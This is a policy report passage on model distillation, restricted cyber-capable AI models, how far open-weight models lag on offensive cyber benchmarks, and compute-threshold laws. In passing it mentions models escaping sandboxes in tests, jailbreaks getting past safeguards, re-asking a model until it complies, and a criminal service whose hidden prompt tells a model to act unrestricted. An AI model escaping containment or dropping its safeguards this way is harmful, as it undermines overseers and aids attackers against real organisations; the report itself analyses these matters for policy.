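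The advisory cites the scale and sophistication of the distillation as evidence of its importance, but doesn't measure what the companies gained. Some of its details are also inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's collection of data for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models existed, so those models can only have helped later versions.

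At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. The earliest activity dates from the first week of July, too late to have contributed much to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out that month.

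### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in Chengdu in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Anthropic agrees that it is widely used and legitimate, and says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones.

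The American companies object to a competitor using their models without permission. Anthropic is in an awkward position to object, because it downloaded books from pirate libraries and agreed in 2025 to pay their authors $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) asked where the line falls between theft and industry practice.

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Much of it was done openly. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

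One American official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No public evidence settles the question. According to CNAS, a clean test would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has.

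Comparing finished models doesn't settle it either. The Decoder, a technology news site, sees support for the allegations in Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks, since a model trained on another's outputs might copy general skills better than specialised ones. But a company that used its limited computing on other skills would produce a model with the same weakness, and CNAS makes this objection about benchmark gaps in general. CNAS still thinks distillation must matter, because it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for competitive firms to pay for something useless. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, since firms also pay for things that help only a little.

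The experiments make the official's account hard to accept without qualification. Distillation works well on a strong base model and poorly on a weak one, so a company that catches up this way must already be good at pretraining. Distillation could still have saved such a company months of work on reasoning and coding. Reuters suggests that it could also undercut export controls on chips by replacing research that China lacks the chips to do. Anthropic replies that distilling at scale takes advanced chips too, and that this makes the controls more important.

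### What the remedies cost legitimate users

Terms of use are the mildest remedy for distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but distillation itself is not illegal. The restriction most affects people who intend to obey it. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research partly because of OpenAI's terms, although a 7-billion-parameter research model posed little threat to OpenAI.

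Account checks also burden small users. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Students and small security teams depend on the same routes for cheap access. Closer monitoring would affect businesses too. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts, and CNAS points out that this may keep those companies from spotting distillation. Improving detection would mean weakening that promise.

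Hiding the reasoning does more to reduce what a student model can learn. s1 depended on Gemini's written reasoning, and *The Distillation Game* found that its student learned something from summaries, but less than from full reasoning. But hiding the reasoning also leaves customers with one less way to check how a model reached its answer, and researchers with less to study. Muennighoff and colleagues complained that o1's lack of transparency was holding back research.

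The agencies' most contentious advice is that companies should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that companies would do this without telling the user. A customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing to complain. Such mistakes seem likely. Anthropic's signs of distillation include large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and a company processing thousands of similar documents or a researcher running a benchmark can send much the same prompts. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that leave legitimate customers unaffected, but it has given no error rate.

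Legal action puts the burden on the accused companies, provided the law defines the offence narrowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, would direct the government to identify and punish foreign extraction of model capabilities. But extraction is hard to prove, as the dispute over Kimi K3 shows. Penalties also come too late once a company has published its student model's weights, because other developers can then distil from the student without accessing the original model.

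Each of these measures makes distillation slower or more expensive without preventing it. A developer can prevent it only by giving outsiders no answers, which would also leave the developer with no customers.

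## Claude Mythos Preview and other restricted cyber models: how soon open models catch up

A developer can also limit access to a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Anthropic cited the model's offensive abilities as its reason for limiting access to a consortium of eleven organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

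Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, but they can wait until another developer sells or gives away an equally good one. In 2026 several groups measured how long that wait is.

### Who gets a restricted cyber model

The best public evidence of what Anthropic was holding back comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers short challenges, in which a model has to break into a prepared system, and cyber ranges, in which it has to attack a whole simulated network. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any challenges at that level before April 2025. One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed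 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

These ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the attack starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

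OpenAI sells its strongest models more widely and varies how much security work they will help with. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky. On OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who is refused can rephrase the request and try again, so OpenAI also monitors accounts. Security teams that want fewer restrictions can apply to a trusted-access programme called Daybreak. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* announced a model for that programme, trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets.

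Vetted access has spread beyond American developers. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and then offered it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The export-control order of June 2026

A government can impose stricter terms than the developer chose. By June, Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5, and what the Brennan Center (2026) describes as its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without its approval. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The next day Anthropic switched both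 models off for everyone because, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* explains, it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The letter granting this access, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and the models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had meanwhile confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations.

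The department's reasons for acting are still disputed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of other models on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and finds no formal testing to support it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two rival accounts. In one, Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. In the other, the order was part of the company's ongoing dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

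The order took effect within a day because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. No government could recall an open-weight model that way.

### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, is the most detailed public measurement of the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a level of ability first reached by a closed model. For each open-weight model, AISI found the closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

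AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight would suit someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

The first four rows of the table are AISI's results. The last row combines a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with AISI's April figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

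| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none given; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5 months |

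AISI's main estimate is that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack. The 6-to-10-month figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

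Other measurements give similar numbers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that the model matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. A separate study, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, found that the previous model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The longer lag on The Last Ones is probably real, although AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. The security company Irregular found the same pattern with different tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of the leading closed models on self-contained tasks, but it solved none of the long attack scenarios, some of which those models could finish. Open models seem to catch up on individual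 skills before they can carry out a long operation.

The 4-to-7-month lag was measured on earlier models. When AISI published its analysis, Mythos Preview had been out for about three months and no open model had matched it. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would be expected between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had recorded.

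The first serious test of how soon open models would catch up was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16 and whose weights it planned to publish by July 27. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a cyber range, on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

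The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 41 flaws come from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Zero successes in 41 attempts would be unlikely if Kimi K3's true success rate were much above 7%.

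One success in ten may still be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real defender might notice the failures, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many victims. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

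In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came behind both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result is a warning that the gap may be closing, though the comparison could overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability. The public versions of American models refuse some security requests. The British and American institutes therefore tested them with safeguards off, which Z.ai may not have been able to do. As long as only selected partners can use GLM-5.3, its scores are also weak evidence of what openly available models can do.

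Rival companies caught up much sooner than open models did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, and by late July four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. AISI attributes this partly to general progress, since models that program better and work more independently also hack better. Limiting Mythos Preview to a few organisations therefore gave Anthropic sole control over this ability for only a short time. After that, control depended on the safeguards of every company with a comparable model.

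### The frontier moved as well

While open models were approaching the level closed models had reached in early 2026, the closed models improved again. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten, in every completed run.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. It has separate office, administration and research networks, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI told the models to gain control of the research network's Windows computers and gave them no further guidance. The models tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened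 cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Several things made the task easier than it sounds. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. No human or AI defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach protected services, but a badly configured router let them skip that step. The older model presumably had the same advantages, so they don't explain why the newer ones did so much better.

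Irregular measured a smaller but still large improvement on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty ratings must be rough.

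The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear in the first half of 2027. That is uncertain, but this date is more useful for planning than one based on the models that are already open.

A run costs $168, so the price will not stop many people from using such a model. OpenAI's refusals and account checks, which AISI had removed for the test, prevent a paying customer from repeating the attack on a real company.

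### Did the small models find the flaws?

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, challenged Anthropic's policy in a different way. It tested small, cheap models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models given the best-known vulnerability, in the FreeBSD operating system, detected it. One of the eight uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

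AISLE had shown the models where to look. The LessWrong post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* quotes the company's explanation that it first "isolated the relevant code". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models were given hints and a description of the vulnerability to look for. Mythos Preview's achievement was largely to find the right few lines in an enormous codebase. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, because a model that flagged every piece of code as vulnerable would also score eight out of eight.

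AISLE conceded the point about context and ran a harder test. Its *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a program that runs a model over an entire codebase without specifying where the flaw is. With it, models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. The scans also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are more persuasive evidence because nobody knew about them in advance.

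An outside test by clearbluejar, *System Over Model, Tested*, gave less clear results. clearbluejar ran AISLE's program with two open-weight models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on the roughly 50 files in one part of FreeBSD. Both models appeared at first to miss the flaw, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. AISLE had found the flaw for under $100 with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model.

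Small models can evidently find some serious flaws when they have good supporting software. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, found something similar with a larger model. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, 67 points behind Mythos, but rivalled Mythos once the testers added software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen thinks its results strongly suggest that equally capable combinations of open-weight models and software already exist. That is a guess, because Sonnet 5 is a closed model and the company didn't test open-weight models in the same way.

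Cheaper models can also make up for lower skill with more attempts. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports on tests by XBOW, which makes automated hacking tools for defenders. Models such as GLM-5.2 finished moderately complex tasks on which their predecessors had got lost six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said users can let these models work for longer because they are cheap, and that they sometimes overtake the frontier models as a result.

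None of this shows that a small model can replace Mythos Preview. AISLE tested models on finding flaws, which is only the first step of an attack. XBOW judged that Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so small models can copy the part of its work that it does best. But on ExploitBench, where models were given the flaw and had to exploit it, even Kimi K3 fell far short of the closed models. PrivEsc-LLM shows that a very small model can do well at a single later step, but no model of that size has finished a whole cyber range.

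### What criminals are buying

Criminals could in principle use the best open model on the day it comes out, but the clearest evidence from inside one of their suppliers suggests that some are far behind. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied services that criminals advertise as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. Leaked source code showed that one service used an open model from the French company Mistral, with hidden instructions telling the model to pretend that it had no restrictions.

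The model answered questions by summarising public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised automatic scanning and shape-changing viruses did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid, which at those prices would have brought in $12,000 to $140,000 if each paid once. They were paying for something they could have had for free. These sales show that some people want unrestricted models and lack the skill to judge them, but one leaked service isn't evidence of what more capable groups use.

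The same study examined 55 documented uses of AI in attacks. Models acted entirely or nearly on their own in five of them, including lawful searches for flaws and tests in which a model escaped its sandbox. The researchers estimate that open models lag by 5 to 13 months on cyber tasks. Both ends of that range are higher than AISI's.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more capable attackers and a rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency blamed freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers matter for vetted access because they sell the use of closed models to people the developer has never checked, so an attacker who can buy from them does not have to wait for an open model.

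### Does the delay help defenders?

The case for restriction is that a temporary lead lets defenders make lasting repairs. If they have the best model for even four months, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and later open models cannot exploit flaws that have been fixed. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for this reason.

Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment that shows how much a short lead might be worth. Agents running on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, while a team that shared information found 266 using 27 million. Johnson says few organisations could afford that many tokens, but 27 million would cost about $62 at GPT-6.2 Astra's average cost in the Zero Energy test. If the token counts are totals, organisations are limited by permission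 to use the model rather than by cost.

Software makers fixed many flaws over the summer. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the head of the NCSC said that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the kernel in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

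This is what we would expect if restricting the models had given defenders more time, but it doesn't prove that it did. Commercially available models, such as AISLE's, also find flaws, and no public count shows how many repairs depended on restricted models. Attackers may also have been slow for reasons unrelated to the restrictions.

The rise in attacks since September began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is in line with the measured lag. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. Organisations were falling victim to cheaper and faster versions of old attacks because they had not taken basic security measures. This account doesn't support the idea that the head start is running out. Giving large software companies more time with a restricted model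 also won't help a firm that doesn't install their updates.

Defenders are also slower to start using AI. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues that they cannot use it as freely as attackers can, which makes a head start of a few months less useful than it appears. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its reply to the Zero Energy result, treats frontier progress as changing the risk to every organisation, including those without access to a frontier model.

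### The case that restriction is futile

Those who think restriction is futile can point out that it has to work everywhere, because one release is enough to spread an ability. Students ended OpenAI's control over GPT-2 by publishing a single copy. In 2026 a rival company matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and an open-weight model finished The Last Ones by July. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and safeguards hardly slow people down. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI simply asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On this view, a restriction inconveniences the people who obey it and delays everyone else by half a year. Stratfor also worries that limits on American models will shift sales to Chinese competitors.

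The lag measurements support this argument for any particular ability. By the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, controls on an AI that can attack a weakly defended network no longer served much purpose. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that, on its long scenarios, Kimi K3 reached a threshold that closed models had crossed early in the year.

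But a developer that keeps restricting its newest model can still keep the most dangerous abilities out of general use for months at a time, even though it eventually loses control of each one. The abilities that Kimi K3 lacked on ExploitBench were the most dangerous ones, and Zero Energy has since shown that closed models can go much further.

The weights of a model that rivals Mythos Preview may also never be published. Training a strong general model costs far more than training any of the small models described earlier, so only a few companies can produce such a rival, and each decides whether to release it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 but then held back GLM-5.3. If others do the same, the lag could grow again even while open developers keep up technically.

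### Who is shut out

A programme for eleven organisations leaves out nearly everyone who writes software or runs a network. The June order also cut off defenders who already had access. Just Security notes that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites an open letter from leading cybersecurity experts and executives in arguing that the order kept developers and security teams from the best tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while other models with similar offensive abilities stayed on sale.

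The political objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted partner. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law because it governed the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the order "standardless". *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* describes it as a significant step towards central control over advanced computing. The Center for American Progress argues that it turned the government's voluntary testing framework into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. An official who can withdraw a model without meeting any published standard can use that power against a company the administration dislikes.

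The events of June are good evidence for these complaints, but mainly about one badly designed order that lasted 19 days. Anthropic's programme was meant to put defenders first, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism. Still, the order exposed a weakness in every form of vetted access, because defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose it overnight. AISI counts reliability among the benefits of open weights, since nobody can take an open-weight model away from defenders.

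Critics often argue both that restriction is futile and that it shuts out defenders, but each claim weakens the other. If open models are nearly as good as Mythos, defenders lose little without it, and if defenders do lose a lot, restriction also limits attackers. AISLE's position is that open models are nearly as good. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort writes that the defensive capability "was, fortunately, never locked inside Mythos in the first place". He has a commercial interest in saying so, although he bases the claim on public records of confirmed flaws.

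How much a defender loses without access to restricted models probably depends on the job. Defenders searching their own code can do a lot with a cheap model and good supporting software. Testing whether a whole network would survive a determined attack requires a model that can carry out long tasks, which is where open models are weakest, so defenders still have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for access.

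## Compute thresholds and cloud customer checks: which training runs the rules reach

Vetted access applies to a model that a company has already trained. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have tried to act earlier, when the developer trains it, by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Their laws require a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP to test the model, document it or report on it. These requirements don't apply to smaller runs, and the laws don't stop anyone from training or using a model.

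A cheap training run therefore falls outside a compute threshold rule, which is a problem only if developers can build something dangerous with so little compute. This differs from the students' copy of GPT-2, which defeated OpenAI's decision to withhold the model.

### The European Union's three numbers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up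 copy of the new text, shows the same threshold.

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

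A lower compute threshold indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The guidelines list eight example models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. So a model small enough to run on a laptop can cross the threshold if its developer trains it on enough text. The developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the documentation requirement for models with public weights and an open-source licence,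 unless they pose systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, the Commission also treats someone who modifies another provider's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The July amendment changed the Act but not the guidelines, so the 10^23 figure and the one-third rule remain the same.

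Alibaba used about 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain Qwen3 4B, and the limit for modifying it is a third of that, or 2.9 × 10^23. Normann and colleagues used at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP to turn it into PrivEsc-LLM, about 1,500 times less than the limit. If they had been unable to estimate Alibaba's figure, their limit would have been 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still about 175 times what they used.

The Commission intended this result. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet it. The aim is sensible, because not every company that fine-tunes a chatbot should have to document it as a new model.

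But under a relative limit, the more compute the original developer used, the more an outsider can add before any duty applies. At the rate used below, someone adapting Qwen3 4B could spend about $460,000 renting H100s before reaching the limit, and someone adapting a 10^25-FLOP model could spend $5.3 million. The rule therefore leaves the most room for adapting strong models, with which cheap adaptation achieves the most.

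### California, New York and the 2023 federal order

The American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's stricter tier. California's law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

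Two definitions in the law matter for cheap models. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", meaning its developer trained it on broad data and designed it for general use, so a model trained from scratch for security work alone would probably not qualify at any size. A "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model for $121 apparently doesn't become one, because the other company did nearly all the computing.

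The law also excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is available in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a free open-weight model gives the same one. Lbath and colleagues applied a looser standard when they justified releasing their repair models on the grounds that similar abilities already existed elsewhere.

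New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. This exemption will rarely matter to students, because they are unlikely to train models with 10^26 operations.

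An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered smaller training runs, including any model made by distillation if the compute cost more than $5 million. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned that this could impose the full set of duties on a startup with $30 million in capital. The final version dropped the distillation clause and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, adopted California's definition of a covered model.

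That clause would not have covered student models like these either, since Alpaca cost less than $600 to make and the s1 training run cost $16. It was aimed at a gap that remains in the California and New York laws, which don't add the compute used to train a teacher model to that of its student. A company can therefore distil a model that took 10^26 operations to train and start its own count from zero.

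The only American rule that set a lower compute threshold for models trained on sensitive data was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

### Where the cheap runs fall

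The table compares the training runs described so far with the thresholds. It also includes DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, for scale. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

| Training run | FLOP | 10^23 is larger by | 10^25 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VectraYX-Nano | 1.2 × 10^17 | 860,000 times | 86 million times |
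| nanochat's GPT-2, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2,300 times | 230,000 times |
| PrivEsc-LLM, adaptation only | at most 1.9 × 10^20 | 530 times | 53,000 times |
| Apple's 1.3-billion-parameter model | 7.8 × 10^20 | 130 times | 13,000 times |
| Qwen3 4B, pretraining | 8.7 × 10^23 | already above | 11 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | already above | 3 times |

Thresholds are easier to judge in money. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. For the lowest threshold, that gives

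10^23 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69,000 GPU-hours

69,000 × $2.29 ≈ $160,000

| Threshold | Used in | Rent at $2.29 an hour | Rent at Runpod's December prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines; 2023 US order, for biological data | $160,000 | $200,000–305,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | $16 million | $20–30 million |
| 10^26 | California; New York; 2023 US order | $160 million | $200–305 million |

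The method roughly reproduces the reported cost of training DeepSeek-V3. At this rate, the model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost $5.2 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

The costs in the table cover only the training runs, so whole projects would cost considerably more. Even so, a university laboratory with a good grant could cross the 10^23 threshold. Only a well-funded company would cross 10^25, and the cost of writing a safety report is trivial for a company that spends $160 million on one training run.

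### How a fixed number ages

Cheaper chips and better training methods have opposite effects on how many developers a fixed threshold covers. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers more of them. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the $16 million run will cost $4 million in 2030. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, whereas only a few existed when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023.

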